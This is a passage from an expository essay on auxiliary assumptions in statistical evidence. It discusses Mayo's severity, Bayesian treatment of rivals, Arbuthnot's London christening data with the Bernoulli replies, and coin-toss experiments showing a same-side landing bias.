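In genetics, the Hardy–Weinberg model predicts how common each combination of two gene variants will be, assuming, among other things, no natural selection. If 90% of the copies of a gene are one variant and 10% are the other, 18% of people should carry one of each. A geneticist who suspects that selection favours these carriers looks for more than 18%. She can find the effect only if the model is wrong, so the model serves as a control, as the fair coin does for the performer. Statisticians also make false assumptions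 for convenience. In *Evidence in Classical Statistics*, Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson imagine a researcher who compares the starting salaries of 30 male and 30 female professors and assumes that the sample averages follow a bell-shaped curve. The curve gives a tiny probability to negative salaries, which are impossible, but this error is harmless.

So the question to ask about an auxiliary is often whether it is reliable enough for the job, not whether it is strictly true. Dethier expresses the role of reliability in a formula for the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after a reading $d$ from an instrument that is reliable ($r$) or not:

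$$P(h\mid d)=P(r)\,P(h\mid d,r)+P(\text{not }r)\,P(h)$$

He acknowledges that this treats an unreliable instrument as giving no information. But it also gives $r$ the same probability after the reading as before, which can cause large errors. Suppose a thermometer has a 99% chance of working, and a broken one reads below freezing half the time. On a July day, when the chance of frost is 1 in 100,000, it reads below freezing. The formula puts the probability of frost at 99%. The correct figure is 0.2%, because a freezing reading in July is strong evidence that the thermometer is broken, just as twenty heads cast doubt on the coin.

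### Checking one assumption at a time

Deborah Mayo's answer to Duhem starts from a standard for tests that she calls severity. As Mayo and Spanos define it, a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. In their informal example, a student's very high score on a hard exam is good evidence that she has mastered the material if students who hadn't mastered it would almost never score that well. If the questions had leaked, the score would be poor evidence, because students who had learned only those questions could also have got it.

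By this standard, 20 heads with the performer's own coin are no evidence for his power, since the coin might have two heads.

Mayo (1996) argues in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that Duhem's problem comes from treating an experiment as a single test of a theory against the world. She recommends asking one question at a time. Experimenters spend much of their effort checking instruments, ruling out outside influences and separating real effects from artefacts, and they can do this without first deciding whether the theory is true. For example, looking at both sides of the coin would almost always reveal a second head if there were one, without requiring any opinion about the power of thought. A machine can toss the coin a thousand times to see whether it favours heads. These checks also rest on assumptions, such as that the lighting is good or that this is the coin the performer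 used, but those assumptions are usually easier to support than the ones they replace. Dethier likewise suggests trying the same tool on a different problem, or another tool on the same problem.

A Bayesian can follow all this advice and describe it in terms of probability. Suppose doctors give a drug a 60% chance of working and think it 95% likely that the patients in a trial took their tablets. The trial is certain to find a benefit if both are true, and otherwise it finds none. If it finds none, the probability that the drug works falls from 60% to 7%, while the probability that the patients took their tablets falls only from 95% to 88%. If the doctors had thought it only 60% likely that the patients took them, the drug's probability would have fallen to 38%. The result lowers the probability of the less well supported assumption more, so a blood test to check that patients took the drug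 makes the trial more informative. For the same reason, a poorly supported auxiliary seldom rescues a hypothesis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formula for the odds, provided that the evidence about the auxiliaries doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true.

A drawback of this approach, which Sober (2004) makes explicit in *The Duhem-Quine Problem*, is that it needs prior probabilities for both the hypothesis and the auxiliary. Mayo's approach avoids them. Mayo and Spanos say that error probabilities measure how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is.

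Bayesians such as the philosopher Colin Howson reply that this ignores base rates. Suppose only one student in a thousand has mastered the material, every such student scores high, and 1% of the others do too. Then 91% of the high scorers have not mastered it, although the test looks severe. Mayo responds that the score is evidence about a particular student, and that a fact about the pool the student came from shouldn't weaken that evidence.

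If a stranger supplies the coin and tosses it on film, a performer without the always-heads power would get 20 heads only about once in a million attempts, so by Mayo's standard the claim to have the power passes a severe test. But on the priors used earlier, the same 20 heads raise the power's probability to only 1%. Here the Bayesian seems right about what to believe. Mayo's standard is still useful when nobody can agree on a prior, because people who disagree about the power can agree that the first show was a bad test of it.

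### Explanations nobody has thought of

A researcher has to know the ways a claim could be false to say how a test would have turned out if it were. Mayo and Spanos mostly deal with claims about the size of a quantity, where the possible values are known in advance. Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson note that tests of the kind Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson devised assume that either the chance hypothesis or its stated alternative is true, even if the two do not cover every possibility.

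Adding the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", makes any list of explanations complete, but nobody can calculate its likelihood. The probability of 40 heads given the catch-all is an average over all the unlisted explanations, weighted by how probable each would be if the catch-all were true. This average can't be worked out because nobody has described those explanations.

The gap matters most when the evidence looks strongest. After the stranger's precautions, 40 heads raised the power to 99%. Suppose the list also has a catch-all with a prior of one in a million:

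| Probability of 40 heads if the catch-all is true | Probability of the power after 40 heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 1% |

The power is still 100 times as probable as rigging in every row, so comparisons between the listed explanations don't change. The power's own probability, however, could be almost anything. Sober's preferred approach avoids this problem by comparing only the likelihoods of specific hypotheses, but then it can't show whether the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is probably true.

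Mathematicians can prove a claim by refuting its only alternative, but Duhem argued that physicists can never be sure they have thought of every alternative. Disproving Newton's particle theory of light would not prove that light is a wave, since it might be something else. Twentieth-century physicists replaced both accounts with quantum theory.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into a historical argument in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of while failing to think of others that the evidence supported equally well, including some that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for instance, supposed that offspring resemble a parent because parts of the parent's body send particles to the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that the same inherited material might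 have shaped both parent and offspring. Stanford's argument concerns fundamental theories about things that are hard to observe. It is less worrying for a mechanic diagnosing a flat battery, because long experience has shown what the possible causes are.

Can a failed search for alternatives be evidence that there are few? Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argued in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015) that it can. They proved that failing to find an alternative raises the probability that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it fits the observations, under these conditions:

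- Once the number of alternatives is fixed, the failure to find one has no further bearing on whether the theory is adequate.
- The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives.
- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and a harder search never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
- The scientists are unsure how many alternatives there are, and at least some of the possible numbers would make a difference both to the search and to the theory.

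The theorem doesn't guarantee a large increase. Suppose a target hypothesis has an 80% chance of being right if it has no undiscovered rival and a 40% chance if it has one, and these two possibilities are equally likely. Its probability is then 60%. If researchers find no rival after a search that would detect nine out of ten, the probability rises to 76%. If the search would detect only one in ten, it rises to 61%. Stanford's cases suggest that when scientists search for fundamental theories, their chance of finding a rival may be closer to one in ten. The condition on difficulty is also hard to meet, since a field may have very few known alternatives because everybody in it learned to think the same way. In the performer's case, it matters who searches, because a magician probably knows more ways to get 20 heads than a physicist does.

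The stranger can also exclude explanations without naming them. If he brings his own coin and never lets the performer touch it, he rules out two heads, hidden weights and any other trick that relies on preparing the coin, including any that only the performer knows. A list of mechanisms is much harder to complete than a list of places where interference could enter, such as the coin, the toss, the record and the choice of which tosses to show.

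### Plausible rivals, and who has to deal with them

Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) lists eight broad classes of this kind, each covering influences that researchers might mistake for the effect of an experimental treatment. "History" covers any outside event between two measurements. "Maturation" covers changes in participants over time, such as growing older or more tired. "Instrumentation" covers changes in the measuring device or the observers. For example, a new school principal may change how teachers record bad behaviour without changing the behaviour. The other classes include the effect of having taken a test before, participants dropping out, and the tendency of groups chosen for extreme scores to score closer to average the next time.

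Campbell and Stanley treated the validity of an experiment as the "relative credibility of rival theories", so it depends on how plausible each rival is in the case at hand. They didn't ask researchers to exclude everything that could conceivably fall under these headings. If a bar of iron sits on a shelf for months without changing weight, and then loses weight in a bath of nitric acid, we can conclude that the acid was responsible without a second bar for comparison. But if students' optimism about avoiding war changes after they watch a documentary, the news they hear every day is a plausible rival explanation.

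West and Thoemmes (2010), in *Campbell's and Rubin's perspectives on causal inference*, quote Campbell's description of the list as "an accumulation of our field's criticisms of each other's research". The rivals on it have some claim to be taken seriously because critics have raised them against actual studies, but a list built this way may omit errors that nobody has noticed.

Campbell and Stanley also appealed to simplicity. If several studies point to the same effect and each has a different weakness, a sceptic needs a separate explanation for each one. Five unrelated flaws, each with a 30% chance of accounting for its own study, have about a 1 in 400 chance of accounting for all five. This calculation fails if the studies share a flaw, such as a habit of publishing only successes. Campbell and Stanley admitted that the assumption behind their appeal to simplicity has no deductive justification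 and often leads to mistakes. Meehl added that the many available explanations of a correlation in psychology "can often collaborate", so a sceptic may be able to combine several that each explain part of the result.

A sceptic may always have another explanation. When the stranger brings his own coin, the sceptic suspects a magnet, and when he finds no magnet, she suspects the film. Such a rival can be consistent with the result and still matter little. Adolf Grünbaum, whose criticism of Duhem Ariew discusses, pointed out that logic doesn't guarantee a suitable non-trivial auxiliary for every hypothesis that someone wants to save. If the sceptic does find one, it still needs a prior. For a rival with a prior of one in a trillion, the 1/e ceiling on the Bayes factor is a trillion, which few experiments will ever approach.

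Whether a rival is too far-fetched to matter depends on the target hypothesis. The chance that a film crew was bribed might be one in a million. A doctor testing a drug with a 10% chance of working can ignore a possibility that small, but someone testing a power with a 1 in 100 million chance of being real can't, because the bribe is 100 times as probable as the power. Small possibilities also add up. A thousand separate tricks, each with a chance of 1 in 10 billion, would together be ten times as probable as the power.

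A sceptic's new explanation should also meet the standard that Meehl set for theorists who adjust their assumptions after a failure. *Appraising and Amending Theories* adopts the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that such changes are respectable if they lead to new predictions that succeed, and a bad sign if they only protect the theory. If the sceptic suspects a magnet, she should predict that a non-magnetic metal coin will not land heads every time. If that prediction fails and she suspects the film instead, her new suggestion deserves less attention unless she has a separate reason for it.

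The person making the claim should deal with the familiar rivals first, since she can often check them easily while the study is running. Campbell and Stanley suggest keeping a careful log of outside events, and they insist that researchers name the supposed cause before looking at the results. A critic who proposes a more unusual rival should offer some evidence that it happened, or at least a way to find out. But that demand is fair only if the critic can get at the evidence. For example, the performer can't fairly demand proof that his coin has two heads if he refuses to let anyone examine it.

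## Evidence from records: the excess of male births in London

In 1710 John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, used London's christening registers to argue that God governs human births. His calculation was one of the first significance tests. Other mathematicians soon disputed what it had ruled out, and later statisticians found reasons to distrust the registers.

Arbuthnot, in *An Argument for Divine Providence* (1710), printed the number of boys and girls christened in each of the 82 years from 1629 to 1710. Boys outnumbered girls every time, though not always by much:

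| Year | Boys | Girls | Boys' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 (fewest christenings) | 2,890 | 2,722 | 51.5% |
| 1661 (highest share of boys) | 4,748 | 4,107 | 53.6% |
| 1703 (lowest share of boys) | 7,765 | 7,683 | 50.3% |
| All 82 years | 484,382 | 453,841 | 51.6% |

Arbuthnot compared each birth to the throw of a two-sided die. If the sides are equally likely, a year is as likely to have more girls as more boys, and there is a small chance of a tie. The probability of more boys is therefore slightly below 1/2, and the probability of more boys in all 82 years is below

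$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{82}\approx\frac{1}{4.8\times10^{24}}$$

He concluded that "it is Art, not Chance, that governs". He reasoned that men die sooner than women because they have to seek their food in dangerous places, so God supplies extra boys to leave every woman a husband of suitable age. From this he inferred that polygamy is against the law of nature. He thought it highly probable that the same excess occurred all over the world, but gave figures only for London.

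### A die with 18 white faces

The calculation excludes one chance process, in which boys and girls are equally likely. The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli proposed another in letters of 1712 and 1713, which appear in *Correspondence of Nicholas Bernoulli and Montmort on Divine Providence*. He estimated from the registers that boys and girls are born in a ratio of about 18 to 17, and he compared each birth to the throw of a 35-sided die with 18 white faces for boys and 17 black faces for girls.

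Such a die makes Arbuthnot's result unremarkable. In a year with 11,000 births, it gives 5,657 boys on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{11{,}000\times\tfrac{18}{35}\times\tfrac{17}{35}}\approx 52$$

Boys fail to outnumber girls only if there are 5,500 or fewer boys, about three standard deviations below the average. The chance of that is about 0.0014, so the probability of a male excess in all 82 years is about $0.9986^{82}$, or 0.89. Using the actual number of christenings in each year lowers this probability to about 0.78, because boys are more likely not to outnumber girls in the years with fewer than 7,000 christenings.

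Bernoulli chose his ratio after seeing the registers, and one can always find a die that fits an average. But he didn't need to choose it precisely. If someone had assumed beforehand that every chance of a boy from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the probability of 82 male-majority years would still have been nearly 1/2, because almost any die that favours boys would produce them.

A stricter test against equal chances did not rule out this rival explanation. The Dutch scientist Willem 's Gravesande also required the share of boys to stay between its lowest and highest recorded values, from 1703 and 1661. With equal chances, the probability of a result in this range is only 0.29 for a year of average size. For 82 such years in a row, it is about 1 in $7.6\times10^{43}$, far smaller than Arbuthnot's figure. Yet with Bernoulli's die, all 82 years would fall within the same range about 60% of the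 time.

In *Correspondence of N. Bernoulli with W. 's Gravesande Regarding Divine Providence*, Bernoulli agreed with Arbuthnot that such a long run of male majorities would be very improbable if the sexes were equally likely, and concluded that in London a boy's birth is "easier" than a girl's. But he disputed Arbuthnot's second claim, that chance would not keep the numbers of boys and girls so close together year after year.

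Anders Hald, in *A History of Probability and Statistics* (1990), finds it hard to see this claim in Arbuthnot's paper. But Arbuthnot did write that, if chance governed, the numbers would very probably reach "the Extremities" at some time. If he meant this claim, he was wrong, because in 11,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads falls outside the range from 48% to 52% less than once in 30,000 attempts.

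### Eleven years too many

To show that the registers were not suspiciously regular, Bernoulli scaled every year to 14,000 births, of which his die would give 7,200 boys on average. In 1703, the year when the sexes came closest to equality, the scaled number of boys was 7,037, or 163 below the average. He took this difference as his limit and proved that the odds were at least 43 to 1 that the number of boys in a year would fall within 163 of 7,200.

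He then counted 11 years above the upper limit: 1629, 1639, 1642, 1646, 1649, 1651, 1659, 1660, 1661, 1669 and 1676. He calculated odds of more than 226 to 1 against 11 years falling outside the limits. This suited his argument, because it meant that the registers varied more than expected by chance, so no special providence was needed to keep the numbers close together.

But the same count is evidence against his die. At odds of 43 to 1, fewer than two of the 82 years should fall outside the limits on average. Hald recalculated the probability of 11 or more such years as less than 1 in 300,000, far smaller than Bernoulli's figure suggests.

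Scaling every year to 14,000 births does not explain the discrepancy. Years with fewer births should cross the limits more often, since by chance alone the share of boys has a standard deviation of about 0.42 percentage points in a year with 14,000 births, but 0.67 points in a year with 5,612, as in 1650. But even with the actual number of christenings in each year, Bernoulli's die would give only about 0.9 years above the upper limit on average, and the probability of 11 or more is below 1 in 100 million.

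His ratio is also slightly too low, since 18/35 is 51.4% and the registers average 51.6%. Hald corrected for this as well by measuring how far each year departed from the overall average, in standard deviations for a year of that size, and adding up the squares. If every birth had the same chance of being a boy, the total should be about 81. It is 169.7, and a total at least that large would happen by chance less than once in 10 million times, so the christenings do not behave like throws of any single die.

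### Wars, clerks and missing daughters

The proportion of boys born might really have varied this much, or the registers might have distorted it. The statistician Frank Anscombe suggested in 1981 that the christening records were a biased record of births, and Hald found support for this in the dates. London had about 10,000 christenings a year before 1642, when the English Civil War began. The number fell to around 6,000 in the 1650s and climbed to about 15,000 by 1700. The three years with the largest excess of boys, relative to what chance allows, were 1659, 1660 and 1661, around the restoration of the monarchy. Seven of Bernoulli's 11 years fall between 1642 and 1661.

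Missing entries change the share of boys only if one sex goes missing more often than the other. For 1661 to match the long-run average, the register would have to lack about 340 girls, or 8% of them, on top of any equal losses. Nobody has shown this happened. R Documentation's *Arbuthnot's data on male and female birth ratios in London from 1629-1710* includes a warning from Jim Oeppen that the effect of under-registration between 1642 and 1660 on the sex ratio is unclear. He also points out that some infants died before baptism. More boys than girls die in infancy, so longer delays before baptism would lower the recorded share of boys, and the delays changed over the period.

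At least one of the printed figures is wrong. Arbuthnot's entries for 1704 are identical to those for 1674, with 6,113 boys and 5,738 girls, probably because someone copied them by mistake. Hald cites the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas Struyck for the correct numbers, 8,153 boys and 7,742 girls.

The political upheaval can't be the whole explanation. R. B. Campbell, in *Arbuthnot and the Human Sex Ratio*, left out the two decades up to 1660 and found that the share of boys still had a variance of 0.00004, about twice what chance would give for years with that many births. Hald's total of 169.7 leads to the same conclusion. The years 1659 to 1661 and 1703 contribute 43.6, which leaves about 126 for the other 78 years, where chance would give less than 80.

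Campbell objects that errors in the data would have to be systematic to have this effect, and proposes that epidemics affected unborn boys and girls differently. His main evidence is that the share of boys was associated with the number of births, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in that share. But he counted births from the christenings, and poor registration would also reduce that number, so the association doesn't favour disease over bad records. Hald's suggestion is supported by known disruption at the right time, while Campbell's may help explain the years that the disruption does not.

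Biased recording could also undermine Arbuthnot's main finding. Suppose equal numbers of boys and girls were born, but parents or clerks left out about 6% more of the girls than of the boys. The registers would then show the same overall excess of boys, and a male majority in every year would be unsurprising. Arbuthnot's table can't rule this out, and neither could more years of registers from the same parishes if the habit continued. Evidence from elsewhere makes it implausible, however. Oeppen gives the normal ratio at birth as 105 boys to 100 girls, and Arbuthnot's totals give about 107 to 100. The excess of boys was therefore probably real, although a small shortage of girls in the registers may have exaggerated it.

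### Who made the die?

's Gravesande thought Bernoulli had missed the point. In his 1712 reply, he wrote that God could produce more boys either by intervening in births against the laws of nature, which would be a miracle, or by setting the odds in favour of boys at the beginning. He believed Arbuthnot meant the second, and argued that blind chance could not have known which sex the human race would need more of. Bernoulli answered that he had never denied that the odds were the work of Providence. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed mainly about what Arbuthnot had meant.

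The best-known version of this defence appeared in the 1756 edition of *The Doctrine of Chances*, published two years after the death of its author, the mathematician Abraham De Moivre. According to the passage, if we saw a number of dice, each with 18 white and 17 black faces, we would not doubt that "some Artist" had made them for a purpose. The passage is not in the 1738 edition, and Diniz and Bellhouse (2022) argue in *Mr. Bayes and the classics* that De Moivre's editor, the clergyman Patrick Murdoch, probably wrote it. One of their reasons is that it warmly praises Arbuthnot, whom De Moivre had earlier treated with some irony.

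In *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, Sober argues that Arbuthnot compared answers to two different questions. "Each birth has an equal chance of being a boy or a girl" describes the immediate mechanism that determines a baby's sex. "God wanted enough husbands" describes a remote cause that might have produced such a mechanism. Both could be true, since God could have made a die with equal odds, and a die with odds of 18 to 17 could have arisen without God. Equal odds should instead be compared with odds of 18 to 17, which the registers strongly favour. The hypothesis that God made the die should be compared with some other process that could have made it, but De Moivre's defence doesn't calculate how probable the die would be under any such process.

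Sober suggests completing the argument by saying that an 18-to-17 mechanism would be very improbable if it arose by chance and very probable if an intelligent designer made it, so the mechanism would favour design. But the registers give neither probability. The first depends on what "chance" means for the origin of a reproductive system. The second depends on what God would want, and under Sober's rule for auxiliary assumptions, any assumption about that needs support from something other than the births. Arbuthnot assumed that God intended one wife for each husband, whereas a god who approved of polygamy would presumably have arranged for more girls.

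Natural selection was another explanation, which nobody in the dispute had considered. In 1884 Carl Düsing showed mathematically how it could balance the sexes. Suppose a generation has 100 men and 80 women, who together have 400 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so the men average four children each and the women five. Parents who tend to have daughters will therefore have more grandchildren, and if children inherit this tendency, it will spread until women are no longer scarce. The argument works in reverse when men are scarce, and it doesn't require monogamy. Selection stops favouring either sex when equal numbers of each reach reproductive age, which requires more male births if more boys than girls die before then.

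Arbuthnot attributed this same pattern to God's foresight, so we can't use the christenings to decide between selection and design. The christenings also don't show that the sexes were equal in number by the age of marriage, because that would require records of deaths by age and sex. Arbuthnot appealed to "Experience" for the higher death rate of men and printed no figures. Such figures would test his claim about marriage, but both explanations predict equality at that age, so deciding between them requires cases where their predictions differ. Sober notes that later biologists, including R. A. Fisher and W. D. Hamilton, developed the theory of selection until it could predict sex ratios in advance, whereas Arbuthnot fitted his account of what God wanted to a ratio he already knew.

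## Coin-tossing experiments

Nobody can rerun the births in Arbuthnot's registers under better conditions, but researchers can repeat a coin toss many times, choose which side starts uppermost, change the coin or the tosser, and film every toss. They have found that tosses of a fair coin can still be biased.

### Where the randomness comes from

In the simplest model of a toss, which the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed in 1986, the coin turns end over end about a horizontal axis, and the tosser catches it at the height where it left the hand. If it leaves at speed $u$ and makes $f$ turns a second, gravity ($g$) brings it back after $2u/g$ seconds. The number of turns is therefore

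$$N=\frac{2uf}{g}$$

and the coin lands as it started if $N$ is within a quarter-turn of a whole number. A coin that spends 0.8 seconds in the air at 12.5 turns a second makes ten turns and lands the same way up. With 4% more spin, it makes 10.4 turns and lands the other way up.

Nothing in this model is random once the coin has left the hand. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reported that the statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper, and that identical launches gave identical landings. People launch coins less consistently. *How does a coin toss?* (George, 2019) derives the curves that separate launches ending in heads from launches ending in tails. These curves get closer together as speed and spin increase, so small variations in a vigorous flick spread the tosses over many narrow bands of heads and tails.

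According to Physics Today (2011), Keller proved that his idealised coin becomes exactly fair only as speed and spin become infinite, but ordinary tosses get close enough. In *Coin Toss Modeling*, Ştefan and Cheche (2016) tested 25 million combinations of spin and flight time that a person could plausibly produce, and found that heads and tails each came up about half the time. The probability of 1/2 in the chance hypothesis therefore depends partly on the assumption that the tosser's flicks vary enough and do not favour either side.

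### Why a wobble favours the starting side

Real coins also wobble, because a thumb rarely sets a coin spinning about an axis exactly in the coin's own plane. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out the consequences in *Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss* (2007).

Imagine an arrow sticking straight out of the side that starts uppermost. At launch it points straight up. During the flight it sweeps round a fixed axis, the direction of the coin's angular momentum, and keeps a constant angle to it. If the axis is horizontal, the arrow points upwards for half of each circuit. If the axis tilts, the whole circle shifts towards the starting side, and the arrow points upwards for more than half. With a tilt of $\tau$, and with $\varphi$ for how far round the circle the arrow has travelled, the height of its tip is

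$$\sin^2\tau+\cos^2\tau\cos\varphi$$

which is positive whenever $\cos\varphi>-\tan^2\tau$. If the tosser catches the coin at an unpredictable point in the circuit, the probability that it lands as it started is

$$p=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin(\tan^2\tau)$$

for any tilt up to 45 degrees.

| Tilt of the axis | Probability of landing as it started |
|---|---|
| 0° | 50% |
| 5° | 50.2% |
| 10° | 51.0% |
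| 20° | 54.2% |
| 30° | 60.8% |
| 45° or more | 100% |

Since $\tan^2\tau$ is never negative, a tilt in either direction favours the starting side. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who helped to run the largest test of this prediction, admits in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started* that he found it counterintuitive, because a coin cannot remember how it started. The effect requires no memory, because the launch fixes the circle and the circle always passes through the starting position.

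*Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss* used high-speed film of 27 tosses, along with coins trailing ribbons, to estimate how much people's tosses wobble. The estimates implied that a coin lands the same way up as it started about 51% of the time, and Diaconis told Science News that people can't toss a coin fairly.

Su, in *Are Coins Fair?*, says that distinguishing 51% from 50% with any confidence would take about 250,000 tosses. A simple test would need far fewer, since about 26,000 tosses would give a 90% chance of a p-value below 0.05. But that calculation assumes that every tosser has the same bias.

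### Why weighting a coin doesn't help

In 2002 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Deborah Nolan published the article *You Can Load a Die, But You Can't Bias a Coin*. A loaded die tends to settle with its heavy side down because it bounces and rolls, but a coin that the tosser catches is stopped before it can settle. In the air the coin rotates about its centre of mass, and shifting that centre towards one face doesn't change how long each face points upwards.

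The claim has exceptions. A coin can favour one side if it is bent or if it spins on a table. Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2017), a statistics blog, describes an experimenter who flipped increasingly bent coins onto a soft mat, 100 times each. The most sharply bent coins did not land heads and tails equally often.

Gelman and Nolan's claim is about heads against tails, whereas a wobble favours whichever side started uppermost, so the two are compatible. Neither a weighted coin nor an ordinary wobble would make the performer's 20 heads much more likely. Even if he started every toss with heads up and had a 51% chance each time, 20 in a row would be only 1.5 times as probable as with fair tosses. But a coin whose axis tilts by more than 45 degrees never turns over, although an audience may think it is spinning normally.

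### Two tossers and two starting sides

Most of the famous long coin-tossing experiments can't test the wobble theory, because nobody recorded the starting side. Karl Pearson got 12,012 tails in 24,000 tosses in the nineteenth century, and John Kerrich got 5,067 heads in 10,000 in the twentieth. Both results are close to half, as we would expect even if the coin was more likely to land on its starting side in every toss, provided each side started about equally often.

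Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku controlled the starting side in 40,000 coin tosses, and the University of California, Berkeley, posted the results in 2009. Larwood always started with heads up and got 10,231 heads in 20,000 tosses (51.2%). Ku always started with tails up and got 10,014 tails in 20,000 (50.1%). Chance would produce a departure from 50% as large as Larwood's only about once in 900 experiments of this size, but Ku's result is unremarkable. The Berkeley page called the evidence "ambiguous".

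Because Larwood started with heads up and Ku with tails up, at least two explanations fit the totals. The coin may have been fair, with Larwood wobbling it and Ku not. Or both women may have had a same-side bias of about 0.6 percentage points and the coin may also have favoured heads by about 0.5, so that the two biases added up for Larwood and nearly cancelled for Ku. More tosses of the same kind could not have separated these explanations, but another 40,000 with the starting sides exchanged probably would have.

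### 350,757 tosses

*Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment. Forty-eight people tossed 44 kinds of coin, with each denomination of each currency counted as a separate kind. Five students and a relative of one of them made 75,036 tosses for undergraduate theses. Another 35 people made 203,440 tosses, mostly at "coin flipping marathons" lasting up to 12 hours, and seven people recruited from Twitter made 72,281.

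Each person tossed a coin in sequences of about 100 tosses. They chose the starting side of the first toss at random or with an algorithm, caught the coin in their hand, wrote down which side landed up, and started the next toss with that side up. If they failed to catch the coin, they repeated the toss from the same starting side. They also filmed themselves.

| Outcome | Number | Share | Distance from half, in standard deviations | P-value |
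|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landed as it started | 178,079 | 50.77% | 9.1 | less than 1 in $10^{19}$ |
| Landed heads | 175,421 | 50.01% | 0.1 | 0.89 |

Someone who counted only heads would have found nothing wrong with these tosses. A coin that is more likely to land with its starting side up lands heads slightly too often when it starts heads up and slightly too rarely when it starts tails up, and over a long session the two effects cancel. The large p-value for heads is therefore evidence only against kinds of unfairness that would change the number of heads.

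### When the tossers may differ

Bartoš and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors. Under their same-side hypothesis, the probability of a coin landing on its starting side was near 51%, give or take about half a percentage point, and never below 50%. Under the competing hypothesis, it was exactly 50%. If all 48 people have the same bias, the tosses favour the same-side hypothesis by a factor of $1.76\times10^{17}$. If the bias may differ between people and between coins, the factor is 2,359, about 75 trillion times smaller.

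The data are identical in both calculations. What changes is an auxiliary assumption about how much one person's tosses reveal about another's. If everyone is alike, all 350,757 tosses measure a single probability, with a standard error of 0.08 percentage points. If people differ, most of what a person's thousands of tosses reveal is that person's own habits. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that individual probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 1.56 points. Even if each of the 48 people tossed forever, their average would still have a standard error of

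$$\frac{1.56}{\sqrt{48}}\approx0.23$$

points as an estimate for people in general. The more cautious model puts the average person's probability at 50.98%, with a 95% interval from 50.50% to 51.47%, nearly three times as wide as the interval from the simple model.

The choice of model hardly matters to someone who initially thought the bias as likely as not, because even the cautious model's factor of 2,359 raises the probability to 99.96%. If someone initially gave the bias a one-in-a-million chance, the simple model makes it practically certain, but the cautious model raises its probability to only about 0.2%.

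The assumption that everyone is alike is also false, or very nearly so. Wolfgang Viechtbauer's reanalysis, *Results from 350,757 coin flips by 48 people*, compares the tossers using a statistic that should be about 47 if they differ only by chance. It is 270 for same-side landings and 52 for heads, so people differ in how strongly they favour the starting side but show no detectable difference in how strongly they favour heads. The larger Bayes factor is therefore not a reliable measure of the strength of the evidence.

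### Coins, clerks and clumsy thumbs

Each precaution in the experiment made some rival explanations less plausible, though not equally so.

The random starting sides and the variety of coins deal well with the possibility that the coin itself caused ambiguous results like Larwood's. Participants also exchanged coins, so one person's habits were not tied to one coin. The data favour no bias towards heads or tails over a small bias by about 5.5 to 1, which is moderate support. Three of the 44 kinds of coin have 95% intervals that exclude 50% heads, which is about as many as chance would produce.

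Recording errors are harder to dismiss. The excess over half is about 2,700 tosses, so misrecording one toss in 130 as a same-side landing would be enough to produce it. A tired tosser who absent-mindedly wrote the previous result again would create this pattern, whereas random slips would pull the proportion towards 50%. The appendices to an earlier version, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), describe an audit of 90 randomly chosen sequences. The quality of the film made it very difficult to match individual tosses, but when the auditors recoded the sequences from the video, they found a very similar degree of same-side bias. If misrecording had created the whole excess, about 70 of the roughly 9,000 audited tosses should have been wrong in the same direction. The audit therefore counts against this explanation, but it doesn't exclude a smaller contribution from misrecording.

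Four people landed the coin on its starting side more than 53% of the time, and one of them reached 60% in 2,800 tosses. In the wobble model, 60% would require an average tilt of almost 30 degrees. These four made only 3% of the tosses but contributed a quarter of the excess. Bartoš and colleagues repeated the analysis without them, and also with Larwood and Ku's tosses added:

| Tosses included | Same side | Bayes factor, all tossers alike | Bayes factor, tossers may differ |
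|---|---|---|---|
| All 350,757 | 50.77% | $1.76\times10^{17}$ | 2,359 |
| Without the four highest scorers | 50.60% | $1.28\times10^{8}$ | 787 |
| With Larwood and Ku's 40,000 | 50.75% | $2.77\times10^{18}$ | 3,295 |

Leaving out four people cuts the first Bayes factor more than a billionfold but the second only threefold. The second comes from a model that allows for differences between people, so a few extreme results affect it less.

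The remaining 44 people still show a bias, and it isn't confined to a handful of them. Thirteen of the 48 have 95% intervals entirely above 50%, and none has an interval entirely below. A wobble can't favour the opposite side, so a tosser who reliably did so would have been evidence against the theory.

### Practice, or something else that changed

At a reviewer's suggestion, Bartoš and colleagues also looked at how the bias changed over time. They estimate that it started at about 51.5% and had almost vanished after around 10,000 tosses, or ten hours of work. Practice may teach people to toss with less wobble, but they acknowledge that exhaustion or fading attention could also be responsible.

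Practice also confounds the comparison between people. Someone who made 2,000 tosses contributed only early ones, while someone who made 20,000 contributed many late ones, so their averages could differ even if they tossed alike at each stage of practice. Once the model allows for change over time, the estimated differences between people at the start are about half as large as the overall differences.

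The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the bias. The four highest scorers all stopped before 4,000 tosses. Without them, the estimated starting bias is 51.0%, and the average decline is no longer statistically significant in a conventional analysis, although there is still evidence that people changed in different ways.

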